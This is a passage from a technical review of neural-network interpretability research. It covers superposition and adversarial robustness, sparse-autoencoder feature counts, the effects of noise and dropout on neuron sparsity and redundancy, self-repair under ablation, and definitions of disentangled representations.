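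Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary entries were active on clean and attacked images, using 100,000 images of each kind. In the last stage, an average of 126 entries were active for clean images, 128 after a one-step attack and 351 after projected gradient descent. In earlier layers, projected gradient descent increased the number by between 12% and 39%. We would expect such increases if attacks activate many features through their overlaps.

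However, attacked images differ from the images an autoencoder normally trains on, so some of the extra entries may be mistakes by the autoencoder. In a related check on a standard CLIP model, Stevinson and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. They used only images that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. With the reconstruction in place, the model classified between 1% and 11% of the attacked images correctly, depending on the layer. The autoencoders therefore preserved most of what made the attacks work, but this doesn't show that every active entry corresponds to a feature of the network.

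### Lower-dimensional activations as a rival explanation

Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for how robust training could lower the reconstruction error without reducing superposition. But the error would also fall if the activations varied in fewer directions.

Suppose two layers have 64 neurons each, and the activations vary independently and equally in all 64 directions in the first layer but in only 16 in the second. Neither layer is in superposition, because each direction carries one feature and all the directions are at right angles. If the activations follow a normal distribution, an autoencoder that describes each input with the eight directions that matter most for it captures about half of the variation in the first layer and about 90% in the second. Standardising the activations doesn't remove this difference, because it changes their scale but not the number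 of directions in which they vary.

Several findings make this explanation plausible for robust networks. Leavitt and Morcos cite earlier studies in which adversarial training lowered the rank of representations (the number of independent directions they span). *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (2020) reports a similar effect from training a network to learn features that are insensitive to attacks. A ResNet-18 trained this way had lower-dimensional representations than either a standard or an adversarially trained network. In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018), Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues instead started by adding a penalty that forced representations into a low-dimensional space. The networks became more robust to both random noise and attacks without adversarial training.

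Robust networks may also have simpler activations because they ignore fine detail. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) treats an image as a table of pixel values and approximates it with a few simple row-by-column patterns. Ten patterns preserve the broad shapes but lose much of the detail. In the paper's example, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 made better predictions on such an image than a standard ResNet-50 did. If a network responds mainly to broad shapes, its activations could vary in fewer ways.

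*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports a related result about inputs instead of activations. It estimates the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class. This dimension was lower in more robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, but even in the most robust ones it was about 250 by one measure, compared with about 10 for natural images.

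More robust networks don't always use fewer dimensions, though. *Parseval Networks* (2017) describes networks whose weight matrices stay close to orthogonal, which limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. Their activations used about 81% and 56% of the available dimensions in two upper layers. Another network in the same comparison, which was also more robust than an ordinary one, used only 0.4%. The number of dimensions would therefore have to be measured in the networks Gorton and Lewis used.

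Superposition could even increase when activations occupy fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As weight decay increased, the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the overlaps of class directions and the side effects of attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ten class directions must overlap in six dimensions, but six-dimensional activations may be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct, so its error could fall even as interference rises.

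Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found that adversarial training made the activations of the language model GPT-2 Small easier to reconstruct. It also concentrated their variation in fewer directions, so either explanation might account for the lower reconstruction error.

As a control, researchers could train the same autoencoders on normally distributed random vectors with the same mean and covariance as each network's activations. These vectors contain no sparse features, so any advantage that remained for the robust network would have to come from how its variation is spread across directions. If the advantage disappeared, the case for reduced superposition would be stronger.

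To show that superposition causes vulnerability in a real network, researchers would have to change the superposition directly, which Gorton and Lewis had no way to do. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes a possible approach, in which fine-tuning forces a language model to build its activations from nearly orthogonal features. It is still unknown whether this also makes the model harder to attack.

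### Counting effective features

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues use a measure that depends on how an autoencoder distributes its activity. If $z_{i,s}$ is the activation of dictionary entry $i$ on input $s$, the entry's share of the total is

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}$$

They calculate the entropy of these shares and take its exponential, which gives the number of effective features:

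$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad F = e^{H(p)}$$

Their measure of superposition is $\psi = F/N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons. In the toy models, $\psi$ corresponds to the number of features per dimension.

The following examples show how $F$ behaves. The last one takes the even distribution and splits one of its features into two dictionary entries.

| Distribution | Shares of total activation | Entropy | Effective features |
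|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 4.00 |
| Uneven | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.940 | 2.56 |
| Even, one feature split | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.560 | 4.76 |

In a layer with two neurons, the even distribution gives $\psi = 2$ and the uneven one gives 1.28. Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. This can't be literally true of the uneven example, because its four features would need four separate neurons, not 2.56. A network could also move from the uneven distribution to the even one by strengthening its weaker features, which would raise $F$ by more than half without adding any features.

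Splitting also changes the count, even when the network stays the same. *Superposition Without Interference?* cites evidence that a smaller set of features can often reconstruct the features in an autoencoder's dictionary. Bereska and colleagues tested how much their measure depends on dictionary size in a small network trained on a simple logical task. When the penalty on activity was 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising, which they attribute to splitting.

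The measure did well in toy networks, where Bereska and colleagues could check it. Across 100 toy networks that squeezed 20 features into five neurons, the autoencoder counts had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. The researchers recommend using the counts only to compare networks, with the same autoencoder settings throughout.

Even using the same settings may not make a comparison fair. If adversarial training made all of a layer's activations ten times larger, the squared reconstruction error would grow a hundredfold but the penalty only tenfold. A penalty coefficient of 0.1 would then have the same effect as 0.01 did before, and the autoencoder might start to split features. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations to prevent such problems, but Bereska and colleagues don't include this step in their list of autoencoder settings.

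### Feature counts after adversarial training

Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction that adversarial training reduces superposition in every network. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks to classify MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing, varying the number of classes from two to ten, and trained ResNet-18s to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They also varied the number of neurons or channels and the strength of the attacks used in training. They then trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and counted effective features on both clean and attacked images.

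The prediction failed. In two-class tasks, adversarial training consistently increased the number of effective features, sometimes to twice the number in a standard network. In ten-class tasks, it tended to reduce the number, by up to 60%, with the largest losses mainly in early layers. Results for three-class tasks fell in between.

In the ResNet-18s, the direction of the effect depended on the layer. Early layers lost up to half of their effective features, middle layers changed little, and late layers ended up with up to four times as many as before. In a network a quarter as wide, the gain in late layers disappeared and the loss in early layers was smaller.

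To compare these results, Bereska and colleagues fitted a straight line to the counts against the strength of the training attacks, then divided its slope by the standard network's count. On MNIST, the strongest attack could change each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a resulting slope of −2 means the count falls by 60% at that strength.

They ranked tasks with two, three, five and ten classes from 1 to 4. Each step up the ranking lowered the slope by 0.745 (standard error 0.122). At full attack strength, this amounts to about 22% of the standard network's count per step. Their analysis allowed for differences in the size of the effect between groups of experiments. Slopes were also lower for Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two datasets, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.047).

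Greater capacity had the opposite effect. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 neurons or channels lost features in every task, while those with 512 neurons or 64 channels gained features even with ten classes. In the ResNet-18s, the slope rose steeply with width, although this trend is based on only four widths.

Two choices in the analysis make the slopes harder to interpret. First, Bereska and colleagues pooled the counts from clean and attacked images, and they used stronger attacks on the images for networks trained against stronger attacks. A rising slope may therefore partly reflect the attacks on the images, since Gorton and Lewis found that attacks activate more dictionary entries even when the network stays the same. Second, Bereska and colleagues weighted each layer by its number of parameters. The last two stages of a ResNet-18 contain more than nine-tenths of its parameters,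 so their gains largely determine the overall slope and hide the losses in early layers.

### Task demand and spare capacity

Bereska and colleagues explain the results by comparing the task's demands with the network's capacity. When the task is easy or the network is large, the network has spare capacity, which they call abundance. They suggest that it uses this capacity to add features that defend against attacks. For example, a network that only has to tell two digits apart might learn several independent cues for each digit, so that an attacker has to disrupt all of them.

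When the task is hard or the network is small, a situation called scarcity, the network already needs most of its capacity to separate the classes. Adversarial training then makes it drop features, and the directions that remain may overlap less. This agrees with the toy models, in which adversarial training usually left fewer features per neuron.

The experiments support the pattern better than the explanation. Bereska and colleagues directly varied the number of classes and the width of the networks, so there is good evidence that both affect the number of features. But they did not examine what the gained or lost features represent, so they can't tell whether the new ones defend against attacks. They propose training one autoencoder on a standard and a robust network together, which would show whether the robust network adds to the standard network's features or replaces them.

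Some of the results don't fit a simple balance between demand and capacity. Weak adversarial training sometimes increased the count, while stronger training reduced it below that of the standard network. In some fully connected networks, the count was lower with two classes than with three. The count fell most in the first layer of fully connected networks but in the second layer of convolutional ones. The difference between clean and attacked images was sometimes large and sometimes negligible. The statistical evidence was stronger for convolutional networks (p below 0.02) than for fully connected ones (p about 0.09). Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for these patterns.

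Because early and late layers differ, a whole network can't always be placed in one category. The researchers suggest that early layers have to drop features because they process simple image statistics that tiny perturbations can easily exploit, while late layers represent more meaningful properties and may be able to add features safely. This could explain why both effects occur in one ResNet-18, but the researchers did not test it.

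### Whether the two studies conflict

Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in robust ResNet-18s, while Bereska and colleagues found many more effective features in the late layers of robust ResNet-18s. The difference in tasks may explain this. A ResNet-18 has 512 neurons in its last stage, which is about 51 for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes but only about one for every two ImageNet classes. The ImageNet networks could therefore have scarce capacity and the CIFAR-10 networks abundant capacity. Both studies point to a reduction in the early layers.

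This is an inference, since neither study varied the number of classes in a ResNet-18. Uncertainty about the layer widths also weakens the inference. If Gorton and Lewis actually used ResNet-50s, their networks had 2,048 neurons in the last stage, or about two for each class, so capacity was less scarce. And if their lower reconstruction errors came from lower-dimensional activations, they may not have observed reduced superposition.

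The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same network. If adversarial training makes a layer use more dictionary entries over the whole dataset but fewer on each image, the number of effective features could rise while the reconstruction error at a fixed number of active entries falls. To settle the question, one could train the same network on 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, with and without adversarial training, and apply both measures to every layer. If the explanation is right, adversarial training should increase the number of effective features in the late layers with 10 classes and reduce it with 1,000.

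Later work has left this question open for image networks. In August 2026, Elimadi wrote that the natural next test of the idea that robust networks drop non-robust features was to apply sparse autoencoders to real networks. Elimadi's autoencoder study, published the following month, used GPT-2 Small rather than an image network.

### Why feature counts don't measure readability

A layer with fewer effective features isn't necessarily easier to interpret. Its features might be patterns nobody can describe, while a layer with twice as many might represent recognisable parts of objects. $F$ depends only on the strength of each dictionary entry, so it would be the same if the entries for "wheel" and "window" responded to meaningless textures instead.

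The count also doesn't show whether single neurons are readable. If all the feature directions rotated together, as in the earlier example of whiskers and wheels, an autoencoder with its directions rotated the same way would have the same activations, so $F$ would not change.

Reconstruction error has similar limits. Elimadi cites a benchmark in which autoencoders with better reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably do better at practical interpretability tasks. Elimadi also cites evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same network and data can learn substantially different dictionaries. An analyst could therefore reconstruct the network's activations accurately and still be unsure which features it uses.

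Adversarial training increased the feature count in late layers, so representing fewer features can't be the only reason that robust image networks often seem easier to interpret. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust networks may replace shortcuts that people can't interpret with a larger number of features that match human perception. They also note that robust networks may be easier to interpret only when capacity is scarce. To test these ideas, people would need to label the features of standard and robust networks, both when capacity is scarce and when it is ample, and then use the labels to predict what each network does.

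## Sparse and redundant neurons under noise and dropout

Random disturbance during training seems to affect neurons differently depending on whether it is applied to their inputs or their outputs. Adding noise to neurons' inputs favours networks that keep most neurons off and let each one specialise, which might make neurons easier to interpret. Dropout sets a neuron's output to zero, which favours networks that spread each feature over several neurons and can still work without any one of them. This makes it harder to find out what a single neuron does.

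### How noisy inputs make neurons sparse

Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons to reconstruct CIFAR-10 photographs after Gaussian noise had been added. Some networks worked on raw pixels and others on 256 numbers per picture computed by another network. The loss had no sparsity term, but with stronger noise, fewer neurons were active on each picture.

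The penalty that Camuto and colleagues derived, which favours outputs that change slowly, doesn't explain this result. It is an approximation for weak noise, and networks trained with such a penalty instead of noise did not become sparse. Bricken and colleagues therefore calculated the expected loss without the approximation. For one pixel, let $r$ be the error the network would make without noise, and $\xi$ the change that noise causes in the output. The expected squared error is

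$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\xi)^2\big] = r^2 - 2r\,\mathbb{E}[\xi] + \mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$$

The output change is a weighted sum over the neurons, $\xi = \sum_j w_j\eta_j$, where $\eta_j$ is the change in neuron $j$'s activation. The last term therefore splits into two:

$$\mathbb{E}[\xi^2] = \sum_j w_j^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_j^2] + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j w_k\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_j\eta_k]$$

The noise adds three terms to the loss, and each favours a different property. The table shows the first two for a neuron whose input has noise of standard deviation 1.

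| Input to the ReLU without noise | Mean change in activation | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (off) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 (at the threshold) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 (on) | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Noise changes a neuron's mean output most at the threshold, where the ReLU cuts off the negative half of the noise and keeps the positive half. This favours neurons whose inputs stay far from the threshold, so that they are clearly on or clearly off. The mean squared change is tiny when the neuron is off, which favours sparsity. Larger weights don't avoid these effects, because they amplify the noise along with the signal.

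The third term, which involves pairs of neurons, favours neurons that specialise in different parts of the data. Suppose two active neurons each supply half of an output. If they have the same input weights, they receive the same noise, and the squared error is about 1. If their weights are at right angles, as they are when the neurons use different pixels, the noise is independent and partly cancels, so the squared error is about 0.5.

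The trained networks matched these predictions. Their neurons had negative biases, which kept them off by default, and long tails of strong activation on a few inputs. Because these neurons took pixels as direct input, Bricken and colleagues could also display each neuron's weights as a picture. At noise levels of about 0.3 and above, many pictures resembled the receptive fields of cells in animal visual systems. Some were Gabor filters, small striped patches that detect edges at a particular angle, and others were centre-surround filters, which detect a spot that differs from its surroundings.

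The sparsity lasted after Bricken and colleagues gradually removed the noise. In a classifier, training with noise of 0.3 reduced the share of neurons active on a typical input from 66% to 45% and raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%. They also trained small three-block GPT-2 language models with noise added just before each block's neurons. At a noise level of 3, the share of active neurons fell from 17% to 6% in the first block, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third. So noise added inside the network can also produce sparsity, as long as it reaches a neuron before its threshold.

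When noise was added only before the second or third layer of a small network, however, the earlier layers produced very large activations that made the noise negligible. In AlexNet, a convolutional image network, the apparent sparsity came from dead neurons, which never activated on any input. Even after the noise was removed, AlexNet's accuracy on new images was about 62%, compared with 82% for a network trained without noise.

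Bricken and colleagues measured how often neurons were active, not whether people could interpret them. Their comparison with biological receptive fields was visual, and they only suggest that noisy training might reduce polysemanticity. A neuron that responds to one kind of edge is easy to describe, but a rarely active neuron may still respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a neuron in a ResNet-50 that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars, and such a neuron could be inactive on nearly every photograph.

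### Why dropout rewards redundancy

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a layer as a communication channel. Its capacity is the most information, in bits, that it can reliably pass on. They ask how much capacity remains when dropout erases each neuron's activation with probability $D$.

Let $X$ be the activation of one neuron before dropout and $Y$ the activation after it. Suppose that the neuron never uses the value zero, so that a zero always means an erasure. With probability $1-D$ the activation survives and $Y$ reveals $X$ completely. With probability $D$ it doesn't survive, and $Y$ reveals nothing. If $H(X)$ is the information in $X$, the amount that gets through is

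$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y) = H(X) - D\,H(X) = (1-D)\,H(X)$$

Reserving the value zero for dropout barely reduces a neuron's capacity, from 8 bits with 256 possible values to 7.99 bits with 255. No other code can do better, because a channel that explicitly marks every erasure has the same limit. A layer of independent neurons with total capacity $C$ can therefore carry $C(1-D)$ bits at dropout rate $D$.

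As an example, take a layer of 100 neurons that carry 8 bits each, or 800 bits in total. At a dropout rate of 0.2, about 640 bits can get through. If the network filled all 800 bits with different information, it would lose a fifth of what remained at every layer:

$$\text{no redundancy: } C(1-D)^N, \qquad \text{ideal redundancy: } C(1-D)$$

After $N=5$ layers, only $800\times 0.8^5 \approx 262$ bits would be left. A network that starts with at most about 640 bits and spreads them redundantly over the 100 neurons can, in principle, repair the damage at each layer and keep them all.

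The simplest kind of redundancy is copying. If one neuron per layer carries the signal for "whiskers", the signal has a 33% chance of surviving five layers at this dropout rate. If each layer instead has three copies of that neuron, and each copy takes input from all three in the layer before, the signal is lost at a layer only if all three copies drop out. The probability of that is 0.008, so the signal survives all five layers 96% of the time.

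These formulas describe the best possible code, which trained networks need not reach, but Marshall and Kirchner found that a network trained with dropout could avoid the exponential loss of information. In autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10, higher dropout rates also concentrated the variation in the activations in fewer directions, as expected from a more redundant code. They argue that this discourages monosemantic neurons but leave open whether it makes a whole layer easier or harder to interpret. Randomly chosen directions in these layers explained more of the variation in the input as dropout increased, so some information may be easier to read from the layer as a whole.

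### More polysemantic neurons, less superposition

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that dropout reduces superposition, although we might expect an increase if dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues trained small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three logical tasks, each of which was to determine whether an odd number of four bits are on. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features, which they estimated from an autoencoder's activity, fell steadily by up to half. The drop was sharper in narrow networks than in wider ones.

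Their explanation is that redundancy uses up capacity, because a layer has room for fewer features if each one needs several neurons to survive dropout. The following example shows how redundancy can make neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition. It lists the activations that each feature produces in two layers of three neurons, where activations can be negative.

| Feature | Crowded layer: neurons 1, 2, 3 | Redundant layer: neurons 1, 2, 3 |
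|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1, 0, 0 | 2, −1, −1 |
| Wheels | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| Snow | 0, 0, 1 | absent |
| Fog | 0, 0, −1 | absent |

The crowded layer is in superposition, with 1.33 features per neuron, but only neuron 3 responds to two features, snow and fog, which interfere with each other. Neurons 1 and 2 are monosemantic. If dropout erases neuron 1, the layer loses the information about whiskers.

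The redundant layer represents two features, or 0.67 per neuron. Their directions are at right angles, since $2\times 0 + (-1)\times 1 + (-1)\times(-1) = 0$, so they don't interfere. However, neurons 2 and 3 now each respond to both whiskers and wheels. Two of the three neurons are therefore polysemantic instead of one, even though the number of features per neuron has halved.

In return, the layer can lose any one neuron and still show which features are present. If each feature is either present or absent, the intact layer has four possible patterns: (0, 0, 0) for neither, (2, −1, −1) for whiskers, (0, 1, −1) for wheels and (2, 0, −2) for both. If a picture shows whiskers and dropout erases neuron 2, the next layer receives (2, 0, −1), which could only have come from the whiskers pattern. Every other single loss can be corrected in the same way.

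A monosemantic code couldn't do this with three neurons, because one of the two features would have only one neuron. With four neurons, it could keep two copies of each feature. Dropout therefore favours redundancy in general, and favours polysemantic neurons mainly when separate copies would require too many neurons.

The dropout experiment doesn't establish this account, though it is plausible. Bereska and colleagues call the result preliminary, and they did not measure how polysemantic the neurons were or how many neurons carried each feature. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some features may have disappeared because the networks failed to learn the tasks, not because redundant copies of other features replaced them.

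### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Neurons can become polysemantic even when the network has enough of them to give every feature its own. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, attribute this to chance in the starting weights and show that both regularisation and noise can produce it. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the work, analyses regularisation in a toy autoencoder with $n$ features and at least as many neurons, $m$. The loss includes a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, that favours sparse activations. If we ignore interference and constant factors, the weight $W_{ik}$ between feature $i$ and neuron $k$ changes at the rate

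$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt} = \big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)\,|W_{ik}| - \lambda$$

The first term is proportional to the weight, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. If the factor in brackets is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, a weight of 0.2 grows at a rate of 0.01, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. Large weights get larger and small ones disappear until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

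Two features may have the same winner. For any given pair, the chance of this is $1/m$. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere and training pushes one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output hides the overlap, and both features stay. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly

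$$\frac{n^2}{2}\times\frac{1}{m}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Simulations followed this trend. But the training data never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron did not hurt the network's performance. Features that often occur together might end up in separate neurons.

This result is a reason to doubt that noisy inputs produce monosemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues found that noise pushes a network to use few neurons per input, which may set off the same competition for neurons and leave some of them with two unrelated features.

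A polysemantic neuron can therefore result from superposition, redundancy, a rotated set of directions or an accident of the starting weights. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) also treats superposition as only one of several causes. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron in a language model may seem to respond to several concepts when it actually responds to a word form they share, such as "bank" for both rivers and money.

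### Why redundancy hides a neuron's role

Researchers often find out what a component does by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. If the output changes a lot, they conclude that the component matters.

Redundancy undermines this test because the test measures whether the network can do without a neuron, not whether the network uses it. In the redundant layer above, ablating any one neuron leaves the answer unchanged if the next layer can compensate for the missing neuron. An analyst who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, even though ablating all three would remove every trace of whiskers and wheels.

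Ablating neurons in groups avoids the problem in principle, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. A layer with 768 neurons has 294,528 pairs and about 75 million triples, so an analyst would need some idea beforehand of which neurons back each other up.

Dropout makes ablation results even harder to interpret because it trains the network to tolerate the loss of neurons. If a network trained with dropout changes less under ablation than one trained without it, its neurons may be redundant rather than unimportant. The same caution applies to ablation tests on robot controllers.

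### Self-repair in models trained without dropout

Language models can also compensate for ablations, which researchers call self-repair. Those who first saw it in GPT-2 Small suspected that dropout caused it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

The model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total that determines the score of every possible next word. McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a player was known for. They then replaced one layer's output with the same layer's output on a different prompt.

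The study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top-scoring answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be larger because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

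After McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these two responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score.

Self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout may still strengthen it. McGrath and colleagues did not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without dropout. They speculate that ordinary training may occasionally break a component and so favor networks that can compensate, but they did not test this idea.

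*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair when single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, were ablated in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied widely from word to word, and sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

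Perhaps 30% of the effect came from normalisation, a step that divides the running total by its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division shrinks the other contributions less. This restores part of the score without any backup component. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model into a state that no real input produces.

Other cases do look like redundancy. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the name. Ablating all three changed the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the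 heads' individual effects.

Gong and colleagues propose a way to find such backups without testing every group of heads. They ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But the analyst must already know which heads are the main ones.

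Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many components that seem to compensate for an ablated one are counterweights, which oppose a signal all the time, rather than spares. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though nothing has taken over the first component's job.

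To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. They used four language models that judged whether statements were true, and changed the activations of the one or two neurons in each model that carried most of the judgement. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, from 1 for normal to −1 for fully reversed, a later component's contribution to the answer should follow a straight line:

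$$E(\lambda) = \text{own contribution} + \gamma\lambda$$

A backup that switched on only when the signal failed would instead stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights, with a negative $\gamma$. Ahmad and colleagues selected the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the task with names were also counterweights, which suggests that some heads described as dormant backups are already active before any ablation.

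## Disentangled, invariant and entangled representations

An analyst who can't rely on single neurons may still understand a representation if it keeps different properties of the scene separate. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. They also describe representations as invariant or entangled, but the three terms mean different things.

### Defining disentanglement through changes to the scene

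Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, defined disentanglement by how a representation responds when something in the world changes. In their example, a single object on a grid can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. An object that leaves the grid on one side returns on the opposite side, and the colours form a circle. The changes of each kind form a group, meaning that any two in a row amount to another change of the same kind, and each has an opposite that undoes it.

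Let $w$ be the state of the grid and $f(w)$ its representation. The representation is disentangled if its space splits into one subspace for each kind of change, $Z = Z_x \oplus Z_y \oplus Z_c$, so that

$$f(g\cdot w) = g\cdot f(w), \qquad (g_x, g_y, g_c)\cdot(z_x, z_y, z_c) = (g_x\cdot z_x,\; g_y\cdot z_y,\; g_c\cdot z_c)$$

The first condition means that the old representation and the change together determine the new one. The second means that each kind of change affects only its own subspace.

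Six neurons are enough to meet both conditions. Two encode the object's column as a point on a circle, and two other pairs encode its row and colour in the same way. If the grid has four columns, moving the object one column to the right rotates the column's point by 90 degrees and leaves the other four neurons unchanged.

Under this definition, whether a representation counts as disentangled depends on which changes a researcher chooses to distinguish. Someone who treats all movement as one factor would accept a representation that mixes horizontal and vertical position. Some other factors cannot be separated, whatever the researcher chooses. Rotating a solid object 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in reverse order, so Higgins and colleagues conclude that rotations about all three axes belong in a single subspace.

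### A score that compares neurons

Researchers usually measure disentanglement on artificial images, because they know the true factors. One common score, the mutual information gap (MIG), comes from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018). For $M$ factors $v_k$ it is

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_k) - I(z_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

$H(v_k)$ is the number of bits needed to specify the factor, and $I(z;v_k)$ is the number of bits of information that neuron $z$ carries about it. Neurons $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ carry the most and second most information about the factor. MIG is 1 if each factor can be determined completely from one neuron and no other neuron carries any information about it.

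Suppose an object is on the left or right ($x = 0$ or $1$) and at the bottom or top ($y = 0$ or $1$), with all four combinations equally likely. The table gives the scores for four ways of encoding its position.

| Code | Neurons | Gap for $x$ | Gap for $y$ | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $x,\; y$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | $x+y,\; x-y$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copied | $x,\; x,\; y,\; y$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
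| Invariant to $y$ | $x,\; 0$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the mixed code, each neuron carries half a bit about each factor, so there is no gap. But the two factors still lie along separate directions, like whiskers and wheels in the earlier rotated network, so the code meets Higgins and colleagues' definition of disentangled. The copied code and the six-neuron code for the grid also meet it. Yet with four columns, four rows and four colours, the six-neuron code has a MIG of 0, because both neurons in each pair carry 1.5 bits. Dropout favours redundant copies, so it could therefore lower a network's MIG without mixing any factors.

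Another score, DCI disentanglement, doesn't penalise copies in this way. A program learns to predict every factor from the representation, and the score is high if each neuron is important for predicting only one factor (*Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, 2026). The choice of score can affect which network looks better. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) compared six scores on noisy images of simple shapes. MIG and DCI ranked networks in similar orders, but the ranking from another score, Modularity, did not match the others.

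### Invariance discards a factor

The last code in the table is invariant to vertical position, because moving the object up or down doesn't change it. In the notation used above, $f(g_y\cdot w) = f(w)$. A disentangled representation also has invariant parts, since the part for horizontal position must not change when the object moves vertically. But the representation as a whole still encodes both positions, while an invariant representation has lost one of them.

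Some papers use the word "disentanglement" for this loss of information. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) measures how much information a representation contains about its input's domain, or setting, and treats lower values as better disentanglement. On one dataset, the value was 0.82 for raw inputs and 0.41 after processing with a standard diffusion model. A representation that stored the domain in a separate part would be disentangled in the sense of Higgins and colleagues, but would do badly on this measure because it would keep all the information about the domain.

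Invariance can still help an analyst rule out an explanation. If a robot fails only in dim light and one of its layers is invariant to lighting, nothing computed from that layer alone can account for the failure.

### The entanglement score

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, use "entangled" in the sense that the robot-arm study adopted. Their score measures how thoroughly points with different labels mix. For $b$ representations $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it is

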